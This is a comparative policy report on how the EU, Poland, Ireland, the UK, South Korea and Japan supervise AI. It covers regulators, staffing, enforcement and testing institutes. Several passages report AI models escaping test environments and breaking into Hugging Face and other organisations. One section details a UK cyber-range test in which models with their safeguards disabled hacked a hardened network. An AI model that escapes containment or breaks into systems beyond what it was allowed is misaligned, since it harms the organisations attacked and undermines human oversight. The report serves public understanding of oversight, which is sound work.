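The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states. It helps keep national enforcement consistent and advises the Commission on matters such as whether the Code is adequate, but it cannot fine anyone. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Board's tenth meeting, in November 2026, endorsed rules for electing a chair to a two-year term.

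The scientific panel has a more direct part in enforcement. The Commission appointed its 60 independent experts in June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). They can issue a "qualified alert" about a model by a simple majority. An alert allows the Office to demand information, evaluate the model and request changes, and can lead the Commission to designate the model as a systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. The Commission still decides what to do with an alert. National authorities can also ask the panel for help.

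### The 2026 amendments

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2027, and those for high-risk AI inside regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The Commission had tied the delay to technical standards that were not ready. The amendments did not change the August 2026 date for enforcing the rules for general-purpose models.

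They also moved some supervision from the member states to Brussels. The AI Office alone now supervises systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, made the underlying model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The Slovenian regulator AKOS lists exceptions that stay with national authorities, including border control authorities and financial institutions. The change makes sense for a company like Google, which might otherwise have had to discuss one chatbot with 27 countries and its model with the Office. It also gives the Office more work, though much of it will come later because the high-risk rules do not apply yet.

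### The first four months of enforcement

The Office faced its first big test before it had its powers. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. 高 reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI breach from a company blog post.

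On 24 August the Office sent its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia (Borak 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Developers of systemic-risk models got extra questions. In September a Commission spokesperson said publicly that the Commission could withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen 2026) described this threat as new in connection with specific incidents.

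OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot escape. By November it was also asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and whether newer models are harder to monitor. In early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which might open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially it was still assessing the companies' replies, and it had not fined either company.

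Any case against them depends on whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Lawyers quoted in October doubted that the Act covered them. But Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that may stem from "the development" of those models. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption also excludes testing "in real world conditions", but that phrase seems to describe planned trials better than an accidental escape. The Commission's argument would be easier to make if the models were already on sale in Europe when they escaped. If the lawyers are right, the Act does not cover some of the most dangerous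 points in a model's development.

### Staff and independence

Critics say the Office is too small. In June 2026, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Pisonero Hernández. The Commission was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies that summer (Fortune, 2026), but the safety unit still had only about 40 people in late September, according to a New York Times article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). That is little more than one person for each company that received the August requests. The think tank Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

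Defenders can reply that developers must do most of the testing themselves, and that the Office can appoint outside experts and call on the panel. A central office also uses scarce people better than 27 small ones. Christoph contrasts the central office with EU data protection law, where underfunded national authorities have slowed enforcement. This supports centralising the work more than it supports doing it with 40 people. Staff still have to decide what to ask, read the replies and recognise a misleading answer. In an open letter in November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for example by checking how much computing power a developer used.

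Legal powers should help to some extent. According to Stan, the EU had spent months seeking access to Anthropic's Mythos model without the power to require it. It has had that power since August.

The complaint about independence is harder to answer, because the AI Office is not a separate agency. The amended Act states that any reference to it means the Commission. The Commission also promotes European AI companies, negotiates with Washington and worries about competitiveness. The New York Times article reported that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that the commissioners were undecided about strengthening regulation because it might do economic and geopolitical harm. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament from the same party family as the Commission's president, said enforcement was not at the level he would like.

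Novelli and colleagues compared an office inside the Commission, a separate EU agency, and a mixture of the two. They preferred the mixture, in which a Commission department works with one or more arm's-length agencies. A separate agency would have been less exposed to trade policy, but it would have lacked the Commission's experience of taking on large companies. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of gaining powers over online platforms under the Digital Services Act, although none of its early cases produced a fine in the first year. Four months of questions is not unusually slow by that standard, but frontier models change faster than social networks. The cases against OpenAI and Anthropic will be better evidence of the Office's independence than its place in the organisation chart, especially if the US government objects.

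### Product rules and AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human supervision, for example by using a web browser or writing and running code. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents badly because it borrows from product safety law. It assumes that a system has clear limits when it goes on sale, that its risks stay fairly stable, and that each company in the supply chain has a distinct role.

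In one experiment they cite, Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop. At first it lost money by selling metal cubes below cost and giving discounts to anyone who pressed for them. An improved version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the Wall Street Journal the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. A test at Anthropic would have been a poor guide to its behaviour at the newspaper. A shopkeeping agent is also unlikely to count as high-risk under the Act, because that category depends mainly on a system's intended use, and running a shop is not one of the listed uses.

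The rules for general-purpose models partly address this criticism. They cover the model behind an agent regardless of the agent's purpose, and they continue to apply after release. The Code treats loss of control as a risk to study, and Gardhouse and colleagues themselves note that the Code requires extensive measures against misuse. Since the amendments, the Office can also oversee an agent and its model together if the same company made both.

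Agents that other companies build remain a problem. Suppose a Spanish travel firm builds a booking agent on an American model and connects it to a third company's payment software, and the agent then empties customers' accounts. The model's developer may never have seen the payment software, and the travel firm cannot inspect the model. Spain's authority would supervise the agent, while the AI Office would supervise the model, and each might need information the other holds. Gardhouse and colleagues expect such divisions to slow intervention. The criticism therefore seems right about the Act's rules for systems but only partly right about its rules for models.

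### The imaginary release in Europe

Suppose the developer of the model that can find and exploit software flaws is in California, has signed the Code, and wants to start selling in Europe in a month. It notified the Commission when training was about to pass 10²⁵ operations, and it has appointed a representative in the EU, as the Act requires of foreign developers. In testing, it has now found an ability that clearly falls under one of the Code's four risks. It must decide, under its own framework, whether the risk is acceptable. It might accept the risk on the condition that the public version refuses to write attacks and only vetted security firms get the full version.

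The developer can send its report on the day of release and does not have to wait for an answer, so officials may first read about the hacking ability after customers have the model. They could ask questions earlier, since they know from the notification that the model exists. If the report is weak, they can evaluate the model, negotiate binding commitments or order restrictions. The Commission could stop the release only if the risk were urgent and it had made a preliminary finding that the developer broke the Act. That finding is difficult to make if the developer has followed the Code.

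A rival that is a few weeks behind has the same duties if it sells in Europe. But either company could launch in the United States first and delay its European launch. The Act's duties for models would then not apply, although criminals could still use the model against European hospitals and banks. If the developer published the weights in Europe, the open-source exemptions would not apply, because the model carries systemic risk. The Commission could order a recall, but neither it nor the CAC could retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

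## Poland and Ireland: one new regulator or many existing ones

Under the AI Act, each member state chooses the authorities that supervise most AI systems. Poland and Ireland both passed the necessary laws in July 2026. Poland gave the work to a new central authority, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence, known by its Polish initials KRiBSI. Ireland gave it to 13 existing regulators and provided for a national AI office to coordinate them. Both countries must enforce the same rules, so differences in their results should be easier than usual to attribute to the institutions. Neither model has an enforcement record yet.

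### How the member states divided the work

By early 2026, only nine of the 27 member states had officially designated their authorities, according to interface's *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), a Berlin think tank's study of the Polish case. Ten more had proposed a design, and eight had announced nothing. Of the 19 countries with a design, 17 divided the work among several regulators. The number of bodies varies widely:

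| Country | Market surveillance authorities for AI |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1, newly created |
| Lithuania | 1, the existing communications regulator |
| Germany, Hungary | 2 each |
| Spain | 7 |
| Sweden | 11 |
| Ireland, Latvia | 13 each |
| France | 14 |

Poland's law has since raised the number of countries with designated authorities to at least ten, but there seems to be no complete newer count. Lithuania was still working on its implementing law in late September, when a parliamentary committee broadly approved the bill and sent suggestions to the lead committee (Seimas' *Ateities komitetas*, 2026). The EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act cite slow national preparations as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected (Dziennik Urzędowy Unii Europejskiej, the EU's official journal, 2026).

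The AI Act's defaults favor several existing authorities over a single one. The authority that already checks a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, also checks the AI inside it, and financial supervisors oversee AI used in financial services. A country that wants a single authority has to depart from these defaults and coordinate with the bodies it bypassed. Population size doesn't explain which countries did this, since Latvia has fewer people than Lithuania but uses 13 bodies.

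Poland's reason was the shortage of experts. The Ministry of Digital Affairs argued that public bodies would compete for the same few specialists if every regulator had to build its own AI team, and that one team would cost less. Lithuania's reasons are less well documented, but giving the job to an existing regulator avoided the cost of creating a new one.

### How KRiBSI lost its own staff

In September 2025, the ministry planned a fully independent body. A commission would make decisions, and a separate bureau with 100 employees by 2027 would do the daily work. The ministry estimated the cost at 448 million złoty (about €105 million) over ten years.

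The Ministry of Finance objected that the AI Act did not require a new state agency. It first suggested a unit inside the digital ministry, and later proposed putting the commission inside the telecoms regulator, which is close to what Lithuania did. The digital ministry then sent the cabinet's standing committee two versions of the bill, one with the independent bureau and one without. In February 2026 the committee approved the version without the bureau. KRiBSI would still make the decisions, but the digital ministry would supply its staff. The ten-year cost fell by 38%, to about 278 million złoty.

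Later that month the drafters weakened KRiBSI again. An earlier draft had given its chair sole authority to hire and manage the ministry staff who would work for KRiBSI. The revised draft left those powers with the ministry's director general, who only had to cooperate with the chair.

### What the Polish law created

The enacted law, Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), keeps this compromise. KRiBSI has seven voting members: a chair, two deputies, and four outsiders, one each from the competition authority, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecoms regulator. Decisions need a simple majority with at least five members taking part. The chair and deputies therefore cannot decide a case unless at least two outsiders take part, and the outsiders can outvote them if everyone attends. The outsiders are not paid for this work, so it will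 probably come second to their main jobs.

The lower house of parliament, the Sejm, appoints KRiBSI's chair for five years with the consent of the upper house, the Senate. Parliament can dismiss the chair only on narrow grounds, such as a criminal conviction, a long illness or a breach of the conflict-of-interest rules. The chair appoints the deputies after an open competition. A minister therefore could not replace KRiBSI's leaders for making a decision the minister disliked.

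KRiBSI can take complaints from the public, inspect companies and institutions that use AI, and fine them, as TVP Info's *Powstanie nowy organ nadzoru nad AI* reported when the cabinet adopted the bill. It can authorise ministry employees to carry out inspections, but it must itself decide whether someone has broken the law. It has no authority over defence or the intelligence services.

KRiBSI can also tell a company in advance how the AI Act applies to a product. The company pays 150 złoty, about €35, describes its situation and gives its own reading of the law. KRiBSI has 30 days to reply, or 60 in an especially complicated case, and is bound by its opinion. If it misses the deadline, the company's reading becomes the opinion. KRiBSI can correct a mistaken opinion later, but it can't penalise the company for having relied on it. This is generous to business, but an understaffed regulator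 could be bound by interpretations that nobody there had time to read.

### What Ireland's AI Office can and cannot do

Ireland designated its 13 authorities in September 2025, including the Central Bank, the communications regulator and the competition and consumer authority. The Oireachtas' *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Act 2026* (July 2026) gives such authorities the power to inspect companies, prohibit products, seize unsafe ones and order companies to correct breaches. An independent adjudicator considers fines, and the decision takes effect only when the High Court confirms it.

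The same law provides for the AI Office of Ireland. In its announcement, *Publication of the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment describes the office as an independent body and the country's "central coordinating authority". The office will be Ireland's contact point for the EU and will run a sandbox, a supervised setting where companies can try out AI systems. It is also meant to give the regulators access to technical and legal experts, help them share information and support their joint investigations.

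The Office is not a market surveillance authority. Its listed functions do not include ordering a regulator to open a case, choosing which regulator takes the lead or overturning a decision. The law gives it "all such powers as are necessary or expedient" for its functions, but those functions are to coordinate, facilitate and support, so the powers probably do not extend to giving the Central Bank orders. The minister can add related functions without a new law, although either house of parliament can annul the change.

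### A hiring tool sold to a bank

The European AI Office would be mainly responsible for the imaginary model that can find and exploit software flaws. A more typical case for national authorities would be a small company that sells a bank a tool for ranking job applicants. A rejected applicant complains that the tool marks down people over 50. The AI Act treats hiring as a high-risk use, so the company should have tested the tool for such problems before selling it.

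In Poland, the applicant complains to KRiBSI. Ministry employees inspect the company and perhaps the bank, and KRiBSI's members then vote. One member comes from the financial supervisor and knows how banks work, but none comes from a body that specialises in employment. If the tool also misused personal data, the separate data protection authority might open its own case.

The Irish applicant first has to find the right regulator. The Central Bank supervises the bank, but the AI Act makes financial supervisors responsible only for uses of AI directly connected with financial services, and recruiting staff probably isn't one. The authority responsible for AI in employment would therefore lead. If the bank used a similar tool from the same company to rank loan applicants, the Central Bank would oversee that tool. Two regulators could then examine nearly identical software and disagree about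 whether the company had tested it properly. The Office could bring them together, lend them the same expert and urge them to agree. If they still disagreed, a court might have to settle it.

Irish companies face a similar problem. While a Polish company can ask KRiBSI, the law firm RPC advised Irish companies in *Ireland's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) to work out in advance which authorities they are likely to deal with.

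### Which design looks stronger

Poland's design makes consistent decisions easier because one body applies the AI Act to banks, schools and hospitals. That body must publish its opinions, with confidential details removed, so other companies can learn from them. Ireland's regulators can sign cooperation agreements and meet in a forum, but they can still reach different conclusions.

Expertise is harder to judge. *The AI Act's enforcement gap* (Króliński, 2026), a short companion to the interface study, calls the need to understand every sector "an extraordinary burden on a single body". The four outside members cover finance, consumer protection, broadcasting and telecoms, but not health, education or employment, where many high-risk systems will be. KRiBSI can invite specialists to its meetings and must cooperate with bodies such as the medicines regulator, but those bodies have no vote.

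Most of Ireland's 13 regulators will probably have few people who can examine an AI system. Sharing experts through the Office is a sensible answer, but it will work only if the Office can hire enough of them and the regulators ask for their help.

Poland protects the independence of KRiBSI's leaders much better than that of its staff. The law declares ministry employees independent while they work for KRiBSI, but the ministry still employs them. It also controls the budget, and if KRiBSI lacks the resources that the AI Act requires, the digital minister must find them. Króliński points out that KRiBSI is supposed to oversee the policy area of the ministry it depends on.

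The choice of the first chair strengthened this concern. *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?* (Łozińska, 2026) reported that three days before nominations closed, the only candidate was Pamela Krzypkowska, a deputy director in the digital ministry. She had earlier been responsible there for Poland's national language model, PLLuM, and for two AI computing centres. KRiBSI may one day have to inspect public services that run on that model. But the law requires the chair to have a substantial record in AI and management experience in computing. Poland is short of such people, and some of them work in the ministry that runs its AI projects.

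Ireland's minister has more influence over the AI Office than Polish ministers have over KRiBSI's leaders. The minister appoints the Office's seven board members, can choose the first board and first chief executive without the usual selection process, and can order the Office to follow government policy on AI. Such orders can't cover the Office's work coordinating the regulators, helping them share information or giving them access to experts. Ministerial influence matters less in Ireland than it would in Poland because the Office doesn't impose penalties.

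KRiBSI and the Irish Office must also promote AI innovation. In Poland, this means the body that imposes fines must also help the industry grow. Ireland's law leaves fines to other bodies, which seems the better arrangement.

Poland's projected budget averages about 28 million złoty (€6.5 million) a year. The digital ministry's claim that one authority is cheaper than many is plausible but hard to check against Ireland, where much of the cost will fall within the budgets of 13 bodies. The Finance Ministry objected to creating a new agency rather than to centralisation, since its own proposals would have kept the work in one place.

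Using existing regulators ought to be faster than creating a new one, and Ireland designated its authorities about ten months before Poland passed its law. But the Irish authorities needed national legislation before they could supervise and enforce the AI Act, as Matheson explains in *A deep dive into the Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026). The government published that bill only on 19 June 2026, according to *Bill Digest* (Lynch and Davis, 2026), a briefing by parliamentary researchers. It became law 32 days later without amendment. Ireland's regulators already have offices, staff and inspectors, whereas the chair of Poland's KRiBSI can't decide a case until four other members are in place.

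### What is operating in late 2026

Most of the Polish law's rules on KRiBSI's organisation have applied since 11 August. Inspections, enforcement proceedings, fines and advance opinions were to start later, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Poland* (2026), and the Polish press expected KRiBSI to begin taking complaints in October. The Sejm appointed Krzypkowska on 18 September by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Sejm* (2026). The Senate had a month from receiving the decision to object, and the law treats silence as consent. Senat (2026), the Senate's June resolution on the bill, included an amendment requiring KRiBSI to hold its first meeting within a month of that consent. On that timetable, KRiBSI should have met by about the end of November, but it is unclear whether it did.

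Civil society groups questioned Krzypkowska about independence at a public hearing in the Senate. She said there that the first inspections would cover systems that assess workers' emotions and apps that "undress" people in photographs, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026). These are reasonable places to start, because the AI Act bans most emotion recognition at work and now bans "undressing" apps too. She also wants early checks on whether deepfakes carry the required labels.

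Ireland's president signed its law on 21 July, but according to Matheson's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 signed into law* (2026), it takes effect only on dates the minister sets. The minister must also set the day the AI Office is established. The government had planned to have the office in place by August 2026, but it is not clear whether it has opened. In both countries, the complaint about the hiring tool will have to wait until December 2027, when the rules for high-risk systems of that kind begin to apply.

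## The United Kingdom: a testing institute without regulatory powers

The developer of the imaginary model that can find and exploit software flaws could start selling it in Britain without a licence, a filing or a test. The EU's AI Act does not apply there, and Britain has no general AI law. Specialists at the government's AI Security Institute examine frontier models, often before release. The developer could invite them to test the model, but no law requires it to do so or to act on what they find.

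### Five principles and many regulators

British regulators apply existing law to AI in their own fields, guided by principles the government set out in March 2023. *Governance of AI*, a 2024 report by a House of Commons committee, lists five: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning that people can challenge a decision and have it put right. The principles are guidance, so a regulator can act against a company only if the company has broken a law.

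If a bank's hiring tool in Britain marks down a job applicant over 50, the applicant could sue under equality law, which bans age discrimination whether or not AI is involved. The equality regulator might look into the case, the data protection regulator would deal with any misuse of personal data, and the financial regulators supervise the bank. But no British AI law requires the tool's maker to test it for bias before selling it, as the EU's AI Act will from December 2027.

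The regulators for competition, communications, data protection and financial conduct coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. They do joint research and compare how their rules overlap, and in 2024 they opened a trial advice service for companies whose products fell under more than one regulator. The forum has no legal powers and cannot settle disputes between its members. The equality regulator is not a member, so the forum would be of limited use to the rejected applicant.

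The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* calls the UK's approach adaptable and grounded in context, but finds that many regulators lack resources, powers and technical expertise. Parliament can also take a long time to legislate against new harms. In Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025), a record of a Commons debate, one MP called deepfake pornography a "glaring omission" from the Online Safety Act 2023, and Parliament was only then correcting that omission.

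Ministers have defended the arrangement by saying that regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd gave this answer in October 2025 when asked whether the Institute would get binding powers, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). This approach works for the hiring tool, because regulators already supervise the bank that uses it, but works badly for a model that can hack, because the dangerous user is a criminal whom no sector regulator supervises.

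### From taskforce to Security Institute

The Institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million of public money. That November, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the government turned it into the AI Safety Institute. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the founding paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), gave it three jobs: testing advanced AI, doing safety research and exchanging information with others.

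In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), the responsible minister, wrote to a Commons committee chair that the new name better reflected the Institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the Institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It still studies the risks of AI systems that act autonomously.

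The institute's annual funding was about £66 million in 2025, more than ten times the projected annual budget of Poland's KRiBSI. In an October 2026 speech, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said it had over a hundred technical experts (Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). The safety unit of the European AI Office had about 40 people at the time. The two counts may not cover the same kinds of staff, but Britain appears to have more people who can test frontier models, though the EU has far more power over the companies that make them.

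Narayan compared the Institute's work with that of the factory inspectors whom Parliament created in 1833, after earlier laws on child labour had failed for lack of enforcement. Only four inspectors covered thousands of mills. The comparison is awkward because the Institute, unlike the inspectors, has no law to enforce.

The Institute is part of the government, and ministers could rename it and narrow its remit without new legislation. Parliament's oversight is looser than it would be for a regulator set up by law. In September 2026 the chair of the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the Institute's director that a meeting request had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

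### How the Institute gets to see a model

At the Bletchley summit, leading developers agreed to let the Institute test new models before release. Within months, MPs were concerned by reports that the Institute had been unable to get some models in time, according to Computer Weekly. Wired-Gov reported that the Commons science committee wanted the next government to name any developer that did not submit its models.

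Access has since improved. The government has signed non-binding agreements with several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It does not appear to have published detailed terms, such as how many days of access a developer must give or who decides what the Institute may publish. A developer can therefore give extensive access to one model and very little to the next without breaking any public rule.

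The Institute tests whether models can help with crime, cyberattacks, and chemical and biological weapons, and whether they might escape human control. It also tries to bypass developers' safeguards. When it finds a weakness, it tells the developer, who decides what to do. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI wrote that the Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its protections against biological misuse, and that some had led to fixes. If OpenAI had ignored them, the Institute could have advised ministers or, subject to its agreement with the company, published its findings.

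### The Zero Energy test

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The Institute then built harder simulations, known as cyber ranges. Its most striking result so far came on 1 December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had solved the hardest of these ranges.

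Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. It took five months to design, build and secure. The security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review its security design. The network has three separate groups of Windows computers, for corporate work, management and research (Zorz, 2026, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*). Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and software that detects attacks on individual machines. The builders deliberately left no weak path for models to discover, unlike in earlier ranges.

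Each model started on a computer with hacking tools and network access, but had no password for the company's Windows systems. Its task was to recover the scrambled password of the main administrator account in the research group, which would give it control of the systems there. The testers gave it no help beyond stating this goal.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
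| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The newer Astra model needed little more than a third of the older one's time and money. It succeeded in all twelve runs, though it might not always succeed. If its true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of twelve successes in a row would have been less than 5%.

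The models did original security research. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The Institute had not seen models do this in its earlier ranges. Its head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the team had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public could not simply repeat the experiment with ChatGPT. Nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms. One Windows feature that protects passwords was off because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the router's settings let the models pretend to be inside the network, so they could skip the intended first stage of the attack. The network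 was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today.

The Institute noted that the models could do better with improved supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide. The router mistake weakens the claim that the models broke in from outside, but they still had to defeat the hardened services behind the router, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

### What OpenAI had to do about it

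The test gave officials evidence they could not have got from OpenAI's announcements alone. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The company had given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating, and the Institute concluded that its own results supported the rating for both Astra models. The NCSC used the findings to urge organisations to reassess their defences, so the testing was useful even though the Institute had no power over OpenAI.

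Constantin reported that the Institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra for four days before its release, finishing on 13 November. OpenAI launched the model about a week later, and the Institute's results became public on 1 December. GPT-6 Astra had been on sale since September. The Institute could not have made OpenAI wait for a second test after the router mistake came to light, or made it keep the safeguards at a particular strength. The Institute and OpenAI agreed about the danger, so the case doesn't show what happens when they disagree. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, disclosure of incidents, or that anyone will act when there is a disagreement.

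### The frontier AI bill

The Labour government promised in July 2024 to legislate on the most powerful AI models. In March 2025, a minister still spoke of a clear "ambition to bring forward legislation", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but that parliamentary session ended without a bill. In April 2026, an MP asked about compulsory safety assessments, and Narayan replied that the Institute's role was to build evidence and inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

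After OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke out of tests, Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider regulation to force testing if that seemed the right mechanism, according to ITPro's *Reports: UK could consider regulation amidst growing 'rogue AI' concerns*. At an event in Parliament in September, researchers and lawmakers called for licensing of advanced AI and a legal footing for the Institute (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say*). In October, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should cover. The November committee report listed ten gaps in British oversight, including the lack of powers to access models, require incident reports and halt a release.

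There was still no bill in early December, when business secretary Jonathan Reynolds argued that a British law could cut the country off from the newest models. He thought no country could pass an effective AI law on its own (*Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (Constantin, 2026)). Britain is a smaller market than the EU, so a developer would lose less by staying away. But the large developers that sell in Europe already have to test their models and report to the AI Office. A British law that required similar evidence would add little to their costs, so developers seem more likely to stay away because of a licensing scheme than because of a duty to give the Institute access.

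### Does having no power help?

Defenders of the present design argue that developers are more open with a body that can't punish them, and some evidence supports this. OpenAI gave the Institute an unreleased model with its safeguards off, and Narayan told Reuters that only the United States had similar access before release. The Commons committee attributed the Institute's work to voluntary cooperation and its access to talent. The Institute also published its test of Mythos Preview in April 2026, while the EU, which could not yet demand access either, spent months asking for access to the model. Anthropic may have been wary of an EU office that would soon be able to fine it, or may have trusted the Institute's experts more.

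The talent argument is plausible, since many researchers would rather test new models than work on enforcement. But nobody seems to have shown that staff would leave if the Institute gained legal powers.

Developers, for their part, cooperate as long as it serves their interests. ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei promising to keep working closely with the Institute and, in the same statement, hoping that Claude could help British government agencies. A developer that wants the government as a customer has an incentive to stay on good terms with its testers. That incentive may be weakest when a rival is about to launch and a test could cause delay. In the race between developers A and B, the Institute adds no penalty for an untested release beyond some embarrassment, so releasing early can still be the better choice for both.

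Parliament could require developers to submit frontier models to the Institute and give a different body the power to stop releases. The Institute would remain a scientific adviser, and developers could no longer withdraw when a test became inconvenient. They might still share less than they do now, because anything they told the Institute could reach the body that can stop releases. Guaranteed access seems worth that loss, especially if the law protected trade secrets.

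### The international network

Other governments have copied the British model. In November 2024, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The American member is now called CAISI. Members compare testing methods and have run joint exercises, including tests of the same models in different languages. In December 2025 they renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The network can't require developers to submit models or members to act on results. China, where many of the best open-weight models are made, is not a member.

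## South Korea and Japan: coordination by a ministry or the cabinet

South Korea and Japan both passed general AI laws while Britain was still debating whether to have one, and neither country created an independent regulator. South Korea's science ministry writes the detailed rules, investigates companies and fines them, while a presidential committee coordinates the rest of the government. Japan put the whole cabinet in charge but gave it no power to impose fines.

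| | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025 |
| Coordinating body | National AI Strategy Committee, under the president | AI Strategic Headquarters, under the prime minister |
| Special duty for the largest models | Report on risks to the science minister | None |
| Maximum fine | 30 million won (roughly $20,000) | None |

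### South Korea's committee, ministry and institute

President Lee Jae Myung chairs the National AI Strategy Committee, which includes 13 ministers and ministerial officials, according to MLex's *South Korea approves creation of reorganized, strengthened AI committee* (2025). The committee sets strategy and settles differences between ministries.

In November 2026 the committee set principles for handling the large number of AI bills. The National Assembly had received 477 bills mentioning AI in 29 months, about 4.7 times the previous assembly's monthly rate. Under the principles, ministries should amend existing laws before writing new ones, and clarify companies' duties before adding to them (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). They should still legislate quickly if misuse of AI puts lives or basic rights at real risk and existing law can't deal with it. The committee also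 created a task force on superintelligence, which has until June 2027 to propose ten additions to the national AI plan.

The science ministry deals with companies. The Act also provides for an AI safety institute. Like Britain's, it tests models but cannot give orders to developers. Both institutes belong to the same international network.

### What companies must do

Most of the Act's stricter duties depend on how people use an AI system. A system is "high-impact" if it could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights and operates in a listed area. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation of the law, lists ten such areas, including drinking water, medical devices, hiring, lending and school assessment. The government can add more by decree.

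A company must check whether its product is high-impact, and it can ask the science minister to decide. According to *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim, a company with a high-impact product needs a risk management plan, a way to explain the system's results, protections for users and human supervision, and it must keep the records for five years. Assessing the system's effect on people's rights is optional, but government agencies must give priority to products that have been assessed this way. Separate rules require companies to tell people when a product uses generative AI and to label what it produces.

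The maker of the bank's hiring tool has all these duties, but the Act exempts "users", meaning those who receive an AI product or service. A bank that only buys the tool seems to be a user. If so, the Act places no duties on the organisation that turned the applicant down.

According to Digital Today, a Korean technology news site, the duty on very large models applies only if a model meets three conditions: it was trained using at least 10²⁶ operations, it uses state-of-the-art technology, and it risks affecting people's fundamental rights broadly and seriously. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's. The developer of such a model must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, set up a risk management system and send the results to the minister, but does not need the minister's approval to release the model.

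### Small fines and a year of grace

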